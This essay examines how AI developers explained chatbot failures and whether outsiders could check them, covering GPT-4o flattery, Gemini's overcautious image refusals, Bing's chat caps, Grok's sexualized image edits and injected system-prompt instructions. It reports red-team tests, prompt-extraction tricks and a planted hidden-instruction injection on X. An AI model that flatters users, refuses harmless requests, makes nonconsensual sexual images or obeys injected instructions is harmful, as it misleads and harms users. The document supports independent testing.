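The praise is mostly deserved. OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its own testers, which is more believable than an excuse because it was embarrassing. Mowshowitz thought this part of OpenAI's account was detailed enough to judge the decision to release the update. Pressman's complaint applies better to the explanation of the training, where OpenAI offered a plausible mechanism but no data.

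OpenAI's defenders could reply that the speed of the rollback matters more than any of this. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some of them to ask about their medication. It would have been indefensible to keep a harmful model running so that researchers could study it.

But OpenAI could have both withdrawn the update from ChatGPT on the same day and later offered researchers a snapshot through the API, with a warning, as it already did with older versions of GPT-4o. This would have carried some cost and some risk, since a few developers might have built products on a model that flatters people. OpenAI could have limited this risk by giving access only to approved researchers for a few months. The harm called for a response within hours, but researchers could still have checked OpenAI's account if they had received a copy weeks later.

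## Pausing or restricting a feature

When a developer pauses a feature, outsiders can no longer test it, and whatever caused the behavior may still be there. They can learn whether the developer fixed it only if the feature returns and somebody repeats the old tests. By contrast, when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, users got an earlier version that they could still examine. A pause in training, which some developers announced in 2026, is even harder to check than a paused feature because outsiders could never see the training.

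Developers often restrict a feature instead of switching it off. They might limit it to paying users, block certain requests, or disable it in certain countries. Outsiders can then still test the feature, but the developer decides who can test it and what they can test.

### Google's images of people

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Gizmodo (2024) reported that within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. Google paused the generation of images of people on February 22, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

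The next day, Google published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a post by Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of Search and advertising. Raghavan apologized and gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all of one ethnicity. But this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time, and refused harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

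This explanation is much more specific than Microsoft's "vulnerability" in Tay, and users could have tested part of it. If Gemini had simply become too cautious, it should have refused requests for "a Black teacher" about as often as requests for "a white teacher". If it mostly refused requests for "a white teacher", general caution would not fully explain the refusals, and Google would have had to say why the model treated one group as more sensitive. A few hundred paired prompts would have settled this, but Google had switched the feature off the day before it published the explanation, so users could only examine the pictures and refusals they had already saved.

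Other parts of the explanation were too vague to test even with the feature running. Gemini's image generator was built on a separate model called Imagen 2, and Raghavan did not say whether Google had tuned that model or the software that passed users' requests to it. It is also unclear whether "over time" referred to changes made in the three weeks since the feature's launch or to the months of development before it. Google released no instructions, test results or refusal rates that could have answered these questions.

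Raghavan promised that Google would improve the feature significantly before turning it back on, including through "extensive testing". He did not say what Google would test or what result would be good enough. He also warned that Gemini might still produce embarrassing or offensive images, and promised only that Google would keep taking action when it identified a problem. The warning was honest about the technology, but with commitments this loose, hardly any later failure could show that Google had broken its promise.

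The pause lasted about six months. At the end of August 2024, Google announced that images of people would return, at first only for paying subscribers and with a newer image model, Imagen 3. Subscribers could then request images of Vikings again, but better results would not have shown whether Raghavan's diagnosis was right, because the new model might have drawn Vikings better for reasons unrelated to the tuning he described.

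Google had good reasons to pause the feature quickly. The pictures offended people, and few users urgently needed a chatbot to draw people. But it could have published a few hundred of the prompts that went wrong, with the results from before and after the repair. This would have revealed little about how Gemini works, and anyone with a subscription could have repeated the test.

### Bing's shorter conversations

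From February 17, 2023, Microsoft limited users of its Bing chatbot to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. It did so after researchers and journalists got the chatbot to become "emotional" or reveal internal information, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long chats could confuse the underlying model. Microsoft added that most users found their answers within 5 exchanges, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

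Outsiders could easily have tested the explanation by comparing Bing's answers early and late in a long conversation, but the cap ended the long conversations in which testers had found the behavior. Microsoft's usage figures show that the cap inconvenienced few ordinary users, but they don't measure how much it hindered testers, who had good reason to be among the 1%.

Microsoft then loosened the cap in steps. It first allowed 6 exchanges per session and 60 per day, and said it intended to bring back longer chats, in a post quoted by Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By March 25, users had 20 per session and 200 per day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). This was better for outsiders than Google's six months without the feature, because they could retest the chatbot after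 each increase. But if it stayed polite for 20 exchanges, they couldn't tell whether Microsoft had improved the model or the trouble only started later in a conversation.

### Grok's image editing

The restrictions xAI placed on Grok in January 2026 were more complicated, and outsiders tested them much more thoroughly. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and Grok has an account on X, his social network, that replies publicly when users tag it. xAI had already temporarily halted Grok's text replies in July 2025. That summer it also introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content.

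In late December 2025, users began asking the Grok account to undress people in real photos or put them in sexual poses. The account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. Over 23,000 were sexualized images of children, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026).

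The first measure was a paywall. On January 9, Grok announced on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images, which shut out the vast majority of users, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. But Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted the same day that the separate Grok app still made images for people without a subscription.

On January 14, X announced two further restrictions. It said "technological measures" now stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to the German broadcaster DW. X also said it would block users from generating such images where they are illegal. Gizmodo called the announcement "pretty confusing" because the rules differed depending on whether someone tagged the Grok account or used the Grok tab on X.

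X did not explain how the block worked or why Grok had complied with these requests. It also didn't name the countries where it blocked the images, so a tester who could still generate them couldn't tell whether the block had failed or X considered the images legal in that country.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, had data from before and after the first measures. Its first study covered 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between December 25 and January 1, and 53% of the images in it showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. AI Forensics (2026) found in an update that the share had fallen below 10% by January 13 and 14. This is good evidence that the surge of these images on X had subsided.

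It is less clear which measure caused the drop. X announced its technical block on the evening of January 14, when most of the measurement period was over. X may have switched the block on before announcing it, but the paywall could also have caused much of the drop by excluding most of the people who made such requests. In that case, Grok might have complied with those requests as readily as before. AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

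Grok's image generator outside X remained far more explicit. Euronews (2026) reported that AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations on January 19 and found that the "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This shows that Grok could still make such images, but not how often it refused, because the sample depended on what users asked for.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a more controlled test of Grok by nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain. The reporters uploaded photos of themselves and one another fully clothed, and asked Grok to turn them into sexually provocative or humiliating images. They made up stories in which the person in the photo had not consented.

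Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. On January 27 and 28, five days after first asking for comment, the reporters tried another 43 prompts, and Grok complied with 29.

The success rate therefore fell from 82% to 67%. Reuters could not tell whether this came from a change to the model or policy, or from randomness, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. With so few prompts, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The two rounds are strong evidence that Grok still made these images two weeks after the announcement, but only weak evidence of any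 improvement between rounds.

It was often hard to tell whether Grok had refused a request or the software had failed. It failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but described the request as inappropriate in only seven of these cases. In the others, it gave no response or a generic error message, or made pictures of different people.

The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined. This is probably the test's most damaging result for xAI, because it shows that developers already knew how to build image tools that refuse such requests.

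The Reuters results don't show that X broke its word. The reporters tested the Grok chatbot, while the strongest measure X had announced applied to the public Grok account, which they agreed no longer produced the same flood of images. The results do show how little X had promised. It had mainly said that Grok would no longer undress people in public replies, though many readers of the headlines probably thought Grok had stopped entirely.

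X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, including whether they had changed anything between the two rounds. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies". The reporters had given the company dates, numbers and a method that it could have disputed, for example by showing from its logs that some of the prompts had failed.

Later statements were no easier to check. In April, after a similar report by NBC, X's safety team said that it prohibited users "from using our tools to undress real people", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. This sounds broader than the January announcement, but it is a rule for users, so X can say that anyone who still gets Grok to undress a person broke it. The same article reports that WIRED later found sexualized deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website. The companies didn't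 answer questions, but the images soon disappeared. This shows that xAI had not cleared them from its own site until a journalist asked, but not that the restrictions failed, because Grok may have made the images before the restrictions.

### What regulators asked for

Regulators can demand logs and internal documents that journalists never see. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting British users. X introduced the paywall on the day of the deadline, though it might have done so anyway because of the public outcry. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. Companies must answer its information requests accurately, completely and on time or they may be fined, according to an Ofcom update on the case.

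The European Commission, which enforces the EU's law on large online platforms, ordered X to preserve all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. A similar order would have been useful in 2016, when Microsoft deleted most of Tay's tweets within days. The Commission opened its own investigation on January 26. Fortune (2026) reported that Paris prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X to include sexually explicit deepfakes.

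So far, the public has learned little from these demands. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page last updated on October 14, states that the regulator has used its formal powers to gather "an extensive amount of information". At that point, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice setting out its views and the evidence for them. It had narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, and planned another update before the end of the year.

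Ofcom narrowed the case after finding a different problem. Under certain conditions, users who had not proved they were adults could still see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. Ofcom raised this with X, which changed its system immediately. According to Ofcom, the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. The episode shows that a regulator with access can find a flaw and get it fixed. But the public has only Ofcom's short description of the flaw and no comparable account of the Grok repair.

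The Commission's case was also still undecided in December 2026, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The preservation order was then due to expire within weeks unless the Commission extended it.

Vergnolle examined the three annual reports in which X assessed the risks of its service, as EU law requires. None mentioned Grok, although X had built it into the network, and one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system. If the Commission agrees, future reports would have to describe Grok's risks before a scandal, and outsiders could compare those descriptions with what happens afterwards. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect the week her article was published, but she doubts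 that new rules are a better answer than enforcing the existing ones.

Ofcom has to decide whether X assessed the risks properly and took adequate measures against illegal content. It could find X in breach without establishing whether the model, its instructions or a missing filter caused Grok's behavior.

### Who is allowed to test the fix

After January 9, anyone who wanted to test image editing through the Grok account had to pay the company they were testing. The fee is a minor obstacle for a news agency but a bigger one for a volunteer who needs several accounts. X defended the paywall as "an extra layer of protection". This is plausible, because people may hesitate to abuse a tool when their payment details are attached to the request. But payment details could also help a developer identify testers and give their accounts a stricter version of the product, which outsiders would find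 hard to detect.

Terms of use can be a greater obstacle than price. To find out whether a chatbot still makes forbidden images, a tester has to ask for them, and the developer's filters can't easily distinguish this request from an abuser's. The developer may suspend the account or threaten legal action. On X, a suspension could also cost testers the account on which they publish their results. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that the terms and enforcement methods developers use against misuse also discourage safety testing in good faith. (Red teaming means attacking a system deliberately in order to find its weaknesses.)

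Longpre and colleagues propose that major developers commit to a legal safe harbor, which would protect public-interest safety research from legal reprisal by the developer, and a technical one, which would protect researchers from account suspensions. Both are necessary because researchers who are safe from lawsuits still can't repeat a test after losing their accounts, and an account is little use to researchers who are afraid to publish what they find. In 2025, Longpre and a larger group also proposed that flaws in AI systems be reported in a standard format and that developers run programs to accept these reports, much as software companies already do for security holes.

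One objection is that abusers would claim to be researchers. Conditions based on the Reuters test would exclude most of them, such as using only photos of people who have agreed to take part and keeping the resulting images private. A developer could also ask testers to register, but it would then know which accounts to treat differently. To prevent this, someone independent would have to keep the list, or some testers would have to remain anonymous.

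In many countries it is a crime to create sexual images of children, whatever the purpose, and a developer's promise can't protect testers from criminal law. Outsiders therefore can't check the most serious of Grok's failures by sending it prompts. AI Forensics could only look through material that other people had already made. As of January 19, it was still finding Grok images of people it suspected were minors, which it reported to French regulators, according to its *AI-Generated Image Abuse*. This method can show that a safeguard has failed, but finding no such images would not show that the safeguard works.

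## Attributing the behavior to an unauthorized employee or to users

xAI's explanations for two embarrassing episodes in 2025 depended on who at the company had edited Grok's instructions and whether that person had permission. Outsiders can't check this by sending Grok prompts, as they could to test its image restrictions. Elon Musk has also blamed users for Grok's behavior, a claim that outsiders can check more easily.

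### The instruction about Musk and Trump

xAI released its Grok 3 model in mid-February 2025. Musk advertised it as "maximally truth-seeking", but within days it was telling users that he and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. It also often named Musk when users asked who spread the most misinformation on X.

Users then discovered that xAI had told Grok to disregard some sources. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a news report that a setting showing Grok's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) had revealed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources that call Musk* reports that a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the prompt with the same wording. Chatbots sometimes invent instructions when people ask for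 them, but xAI soon confirmed that this one was real.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder and its head of engineering, confirmed on X that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results saying*). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He added that Musk had not been involved at any point and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and concluded that "the system is working as it should".

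The employee's previous job at OpenAI does not explain how the change reached the public. Musk was feuding with OpenAI's executives at the time, so mentioning the job also shifted some of the blame to a rival. Babuschkin's account of the approval process is also unclear. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) adds that xAI reportedly missed the change in a review before a larger update. If a reviewer looked at the update and let the line through, the employee was not the only one at fault.

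Outsiders could at least compare Grok's answers. Nolan's article, published after Babuschkin announced the reversal, quotes Grok's answer "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation". A single answer is weak evidence, but one would expect it if the instruction had been suppressing such answers and xAI had removed it.

By April 13, Grok's answer had changed again. The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 both called it difficult to identify the biggest spreader of misinformation, even when the question was rephrased or followed up. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have used other controls, such as further training. The change could also have been a side effect of an update with another purpose. When someone called for more transparency about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".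 The behavior that xAI had blamed on a newcomer's mistake had partly returned within two months, and this time xAI gave no explanation that outsiders could examine.

### "White genocide" in unrelated replies

For several hours on May 14, 2025, the Grok account on X repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that white farmers are the victims of an extermination campaign. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered correctly and then turned to South Africa without a transition (Fortune, 2025). It did the same when other users asked about a baseball player's salary or a picture of a dog.

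Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document Grok's repeated references to "white genocide." CNBC reproduced them, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. This confirmed the behavior but not its cause. Two computer scientists told 404 Media, in *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), that they suspected the system prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* summarizes their reasoning that someone who wanted to change a chatbot's answers very quickly, with no regard for side effects, would edit the prompt.

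Grok's own answers were poor evidence of its instructions. CNBC got the answer that nobody had programmed Grok to promote "white genocide", but other users got the answer that it had instructions to do so. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got it to produce the supposed text of the instructions. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* quotes a version requiring Grok to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and raise it "even if the query is unrelated". Platformer warned that Grok could have made this up.

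xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on May 15, it posted a statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces in full. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, "an unauthorized modification was made" to the prompt of the Grok account on X. The change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", violated xAI's policies and values, and circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

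| | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the instruction | Users found it and xAI confirmed it | xAI did not publish it; Grok supplied an unverified version |
| Time of the change | Not given | About 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14 |
| Who made it | An unnamed former OpenAI employee | Not given |
| Motive | The employee "thought it would help" | Not given |
| How it got past review | The employee asked nobody; a review reportedly missed it | Someone "circumvented" the review; no details |

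The May statement contains less that outsiders could use than Babuschkin's posts, though it looks more precise because it includes a time. In February, outsiders already had the instruction. Engadget noted that xAI also didn't say what had happened to whoever made the change, and heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that the company didn't explain how the change could go unnoticed at first.

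Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* observed that xAI strongly hinted at an insider but never wrote that an employee had done it. xAI came closest when it promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. Some coverage, such as *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, nevertheless reports that xAI blamed an employee. If an executive or a contractor turned out to be responsible, xAI could truthfully reply that it had never said otherwise.

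xAI's description of the change is also incomplete. An instruction to give a specific response on a political topic would explain a strange answer to a question about South Africa, but not why Grok raised South Africa under a question about baseball. The text that Grok produced would explain this. But that text doesn't fit the replies perfectly either, because in one that Fortune quotes, Grok noted that courts had dismissed "white genocide" as a myth. Either Grok garbled the instruction when repeating it, or its training partly resisted the instruction. If xAI had published the exact words, anyone with access to the same model could have added them to a prompt and checked whether they produced the same replies.

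On May 15, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed this to the same unauthorized change, while The Decoder wrote that xAI had not clarified whether there was a link. Grok had stopped talking about South Africa within hours on May 14, so if xAI had restored the old prompt by then, the change could not have directly caused an answer the next day. xAI never published when it restored the prompt. Without that time and the text of the change, outsiders can't check whether it caused the Holocaust answer or almost any other bad answer from that week.

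### Evidence that would settle it

The employee explanation consists of two claims, that somebody edited the prompt and that nobody with authority had approved the edit. Outsiders had good evidence of the edit even before xAI confirmed it, but almost all of the evidence for the second claim is inside the company.

Software companies normally keep a history of changes to their code. If xAI did this for its prompts, the history would show the old and new wording, the account that made the edit, and whether anyone approved it. Access logs would show whether that account normally had permission to edit the prompt. If these records showed that a manager approved the edit, they would refute xAI's explanation. A missing approval would support it, but someone senior could still have asked for the change in a conversation or private message. To rule that out, an investigator would have to read the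 messages and question the person who made the edit.

xAI could have let an outside investigator do this without naming the employee in public. It had a fair reason to withhold the name, since an engineer blamed for spreading racist propaganda might face threats. This doesn't justify withholding the wording of the instruction or a description of how it got past review, unless other people could still have exploited the same weakness.

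Courts can also force companies to hand over internal records. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, who left xAI in September 2025, is suing the company in California. He claims he lost his job after repeatedly warning about Grok, including that it could spread discrimination. No court has tested his claims, and these warnings are not about the two prompt changes. But if the case goes ahead, the public could learn how xAI handled internal objections to Grok's behavior.

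### A lapse or an excuse

xAI plausibly just had poor control over its prompts. It was a young company that had built a leading model in about a year, and a small team in a hurry may let many engineers edit a prompt directly. Both changes were also clumsy, since users could extract the prompt containing the February instruction, and the May one disrupted so many conversations that people noticed within hours. A company with a considered plan to shift Grok's politics would probably have done it more quietly.

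The less charitable reading is that xAI wanted these instructions and disowned them once they became embarrassing. The February instruction protected Musk from criticism, and the May one promoted a narrative he had often repeated. On May 13, he shared a post claiming that hundreds of white crosses along a South African road each stood for a murdered white farmer. Grok told users who asked about the claim that the crosses commemorated farmers of every race, and its strange replies began the next day.

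Gizmodo suspected Musk himself but conceded that it had no proof. It noted that 3:15 AM in California was early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was about to land, but this shows only that the hour doesn't rule him out. The fact that both changes favored Musk is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an unauthorized edit that made Grok worse at arithmetic probably wouldn't have made the news. Platformer also pointed out that Grok often contradicted Musk on subjects such as immigration, which is hard to reconcile with constant interference by him.

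Gizmodo also mentions a possibility between these readings, that workers who had seen Grok correct Musk wanted to tilt it in their boss's favor. This is plausible given what happened in February, when, according to The Decoder, xAI responded to the death penalty answers by adding a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases. An engineer who saw xAI handle an embarrassing answer about Musk and Trump this way could easily have thought the company would welcome another such line. The edit would then have been unauthorized, as xAI claimed, but the company's own habits would have encouraged it.

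The evidence therefore supports xAI's claim that prompt edits caused the behavior much better than its claim that the edits were unauthorized. Even if they were unauthorized, that excuses xAI less than it seems to. xAI decided who could edit the prompt and what checks an edit had to pass, and in both cases users noticed the problem before the company announced it.

### Twice in three months

Less than twelve weeks before the May change, Babuschkin had said that the system was working as it should, meaning that users had been able to read the prompt and report the problem. This safeguard is useful, but it only works after a bad instruction is already in use, and even then xAI didn't fully support it. The Decoder noted that the prompt itself told Grok never to reveal its contents, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident. He later deleted a post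 in which he had defended the company's openness about its prompts and described the employee's change. Willison could quote the post in July only because someone had saved a screenshot.

Whatever xAI did after February was not enough to stop one person, or a few, from changing what Grok told the public, though the repetition doesn't show who made either change. If xAI's explanation is true, this is a serious failure, because the company already knew it could happen. The other possibility is that the explanation is false and xAI reused it after getting away with it the first time.

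In May, xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour monitoring team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed. It also promised to publish the prompts, which gave outsiders something to inspect. Platformer welcomed the monitoring team but doubted that xAI would follow through, and reported that the company had just missed its own deadline for finalizing a safety framework.

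Outsiders can't see whether the review rule exists. xAI did not offer to publish review records or say who would review changes. Another unauthorized change would suggest that the rule had failed, but outsiders probably wouldn't know a change was unauthorized unless xAI said so. A review also can't help when the reviewers approve a bad instruction. When Grok posted antisemitic replies in July 2025, xAI blamed lines in its own prompt.

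The promised monitoring team should be easier to check because outsiders can measure how long bad behavior lasts. However, xAI set no target for response times, so no specific delay would break its promise. The worst failure so far came that winter, when the Grok account posted sexualized images of women for days. A team watching around the clock would almost certainly have noticed them. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI never set up the team, the team covered only text, or it lacked the authority to stop a popular feature.

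### Blaming users

Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by users for Tay's tweets in 2016, and Musk has given similar explanations for Grok. After Grok posted antisemitic replies in July 2025, he wrote that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". This was partly right. xAI's own analysis, which Willison quotes, found that Grok had reinforced leanings that users had already introduced, including hate speech. But the analysis traced this behavior to instructions telling Grok to match the tone of a post and not to fear offending people. PolitiFact also connected the replies to changes that xAI had made to Grok's instructions over the July 4 weekend.

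Ian Bicking, a software developer whom Willison quotes, doubted that the prompt could be the whole explanation. He argued that a small change to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. His objection applies to blaming an employee as well as to blaming users, because neither explains why Grok followed a bad instruction so readily.

In November 2025, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly, for instance by rating him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated it, meaning that users had worded their requests to trick it into absurd answers. Anyone with an account can test this claim, unlike a claim about who had permission to edit a prompt. If Musk was right, the flattery should disappear when users don't ask trick questions.

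A tester could repeatedly ask Grok, in neutral words, whether Musk or a given athlete is fitter, and then ask the same about other businessmen of Musk's age. If Grok ranked Musk above the athletes but didn't rank the other businessmen above them, users would not have needed to trick it into praising him. If it praised Musk only after leading questions, he would be right to blame users' prompts. People could also check the original cases, because Grok's replies on X normally appear below the posts that prompted them. But replies can be deleted, as many of the "white genocide" replies were in May.

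Earlier behavior gave reason to doubt that Grok favored Musk only when users tricked it. In July 2025, Willison and others found that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. xAI confirmed that the question "What do you think?" could cause this, because the model looked for xAI's or Musk's views to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the prompt to require independent analysis. The incident shows that a neutral question could make an earlier version defer to Musk, though the praise in November may have had a different cause.

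Users can manipulate Grok's answers even to a tester's neutral questions, because Grok also searches other people's posts on X. In February 2025, the user Fabian Stelzer planted hidden instructions on X next to an invented word. According to Willison, anyone who then used the word in a question to Grok got a haiku praising an AI product. Someone could plant praise of Musk in the same way, and a tester who asked a neutral question would get it. To rule this out, testers would have to repeat their questions on a version of Grok that can't search X, before xAI changes the model or its prompt.

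## Publishing system prompts and source code

In May 2025, xAI began publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, after an edit to Grok's instructions had made it bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. In July 2026, after a researcher caught xAI's coding tool uploading users' files, the company published the tool's source code there too. Outsiders can test published prompts and code, but how much they can learn depends on whether the company actually runs what it published.

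### What a public change history shows

xAI's repository, its public collection of prompt files, included instructions for the Grok 3 chat assistant, for the Grok account on X, and for features that summarize search results and explain posts, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*. Readers learned, for example, that xAI had instructed Grok to be "extremely skeptical", as TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports. By November 2025, xAI had added Grok 4's instructions and the text it inserts when other companies use Grok through the API, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

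GitHub keeps the earlier versions of every file. For each saved set of changes, called a commit, the site shows the lines removed and added. This is useful because a system prompt can run to thousands of words, and someone comparing two versions by eye could easily miss a deleted sentence.

When xAI changed Grok 4's prompt in July 2025 to stop it from looking up Musk's views, Willison (2025) linked to the commit. The fix was unusually easy to check, because readers could confirm that xAI had added the line requiring independent analysis, and anyone with access to Grok 4 could ask the old questions again.

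xAI put its first prompts online in a single commit, without the earlier versions, so the public history doesn't show the edit about South Africa that led to the release. A commenter pointed this out in *X Reveals Grok System Prompt*, a forum thread started by the user isaacfrond, and added that a public repository doesn't guarantee that the company uses the same text in its live product.

Outsiders can also use old prompts to recreate old behavior. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how New York Times reporters sent Grok 41 political questions through the API, using prompts from different dates. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, which encouraged "politically incorrect" answers, it replied that the left had been associated with more violent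 incidents. By July 11, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, although Grok still leaned left on subjects such as abortion.

If the reporters used the same model throughout, only the instructions differed, so the instructions probably caused most of the shift. This is much better evidence than a comparison of Grok's old and new posts on X, because xAI could have changed the model, the prompt and the search tools between them. But if xAI left an instruction out of its repository, the Times's recreated versions of Grok lacked it too.

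### Comparing a published prompt with the live one

People usually check a published prompt by getting the chatbot to repeat its instructions. Language models are very good at repeating text they have just been given, but they sometimes invent instructions. If several people use different tricks and get the same text, it is probably real, and they can compare it with the published version line by line. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public archive, collects extracted prompts from products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

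These comparisons show that Anthropic's published prompts are incomplete. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The older prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a warning, and the newer one doesn't mention this. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described detailed rules for ending conversations and said they came from separate blocks of instructions that Anthropic adds for particular features. Someone who read only the published prompts might conclude that Anthropic had removed the ability.

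This description would be weak evidence by itself, but the extracted prompt for Fable 5 supports it. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* contrasts the short core that Anthropic publishes with the full text, which also contains instructions for memory and tools.

Trying to extract a system prompt doesn't always give a clear answer. In July 2025, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version of Grok 4, for its system prompt, and it replied "Unable to show system prompt". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison first took this as a deliberate block, which would have contradicted xAI's earlier statement that it did not protect its prompts. He later added that the chat window might have failed to display some of the prompt's formatting tags. Another user obtained prompt text by asking Grok to rewrite the tags, but Willison noted that Grok 4 Heavy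 might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt in a web search and copied that.

Publishing a prompt can therefore make this test less reliable. If a chatbot can search the web, a perfect match between the extracted and published prompts may just mean that the chatbot found the published one. Testers should switch off web search first, if the product lets them.

### The lines missing from xAI's repository

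Over the July 4 weekend of 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, PolitiFact). On July 8, the Grok account praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts, stopped the account from replying in text, and removed the line. Readers had seen the line appear shortly before the posts and disappear right after them, which made it the obvious possible cause.

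xAI's apology a few days later gave a different cause. It blamed an update to code "upstream" of the Grok account, meaning software that prepares the material before it reaches the model. The update had brought in "deprecated" instructions, which xAI no longer intended to use, and it was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the account, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said the language model itself was not the cause.

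The company also said it had run ablations to find the lines responsible, and Willison (2025) quotes the three it named. Two were the lines about matching a post's tone and being "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The third was an instruction for Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

Willison found that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. He criticized xAI for updating the repository by hand and urged the company to have it update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Gruber (2025), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, observed that xAI's main argument for trusting it after May was that it published its prompts, and that it had not published all of them.

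The missing line is consistent with xAI's explanation. If old instructions came back by accident, nobody at the company would have known to publish them during those 16 hours. If xAI had stopped using them before May 2025, when the repository's history starts, the repository would never have contained them. But the episode shows that a published prompt is only the text a company says it uses, which may differ from what the model receives. Even careful readers of the published prompt on July 8 had no way to tell that it was incomplete.

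xAI did publish the wording of the three lines, which it had not done for the instruction behind the May incident. This made an outside test possible. A tester with API access to the Grok model of early July could have run it with neither the published "politically incorrect" line nor the three old lines, with each of them separately, and with both. The tester would then have given all four versions the same few hundred posts, some of them extremist, and counted the antisemitic replies.

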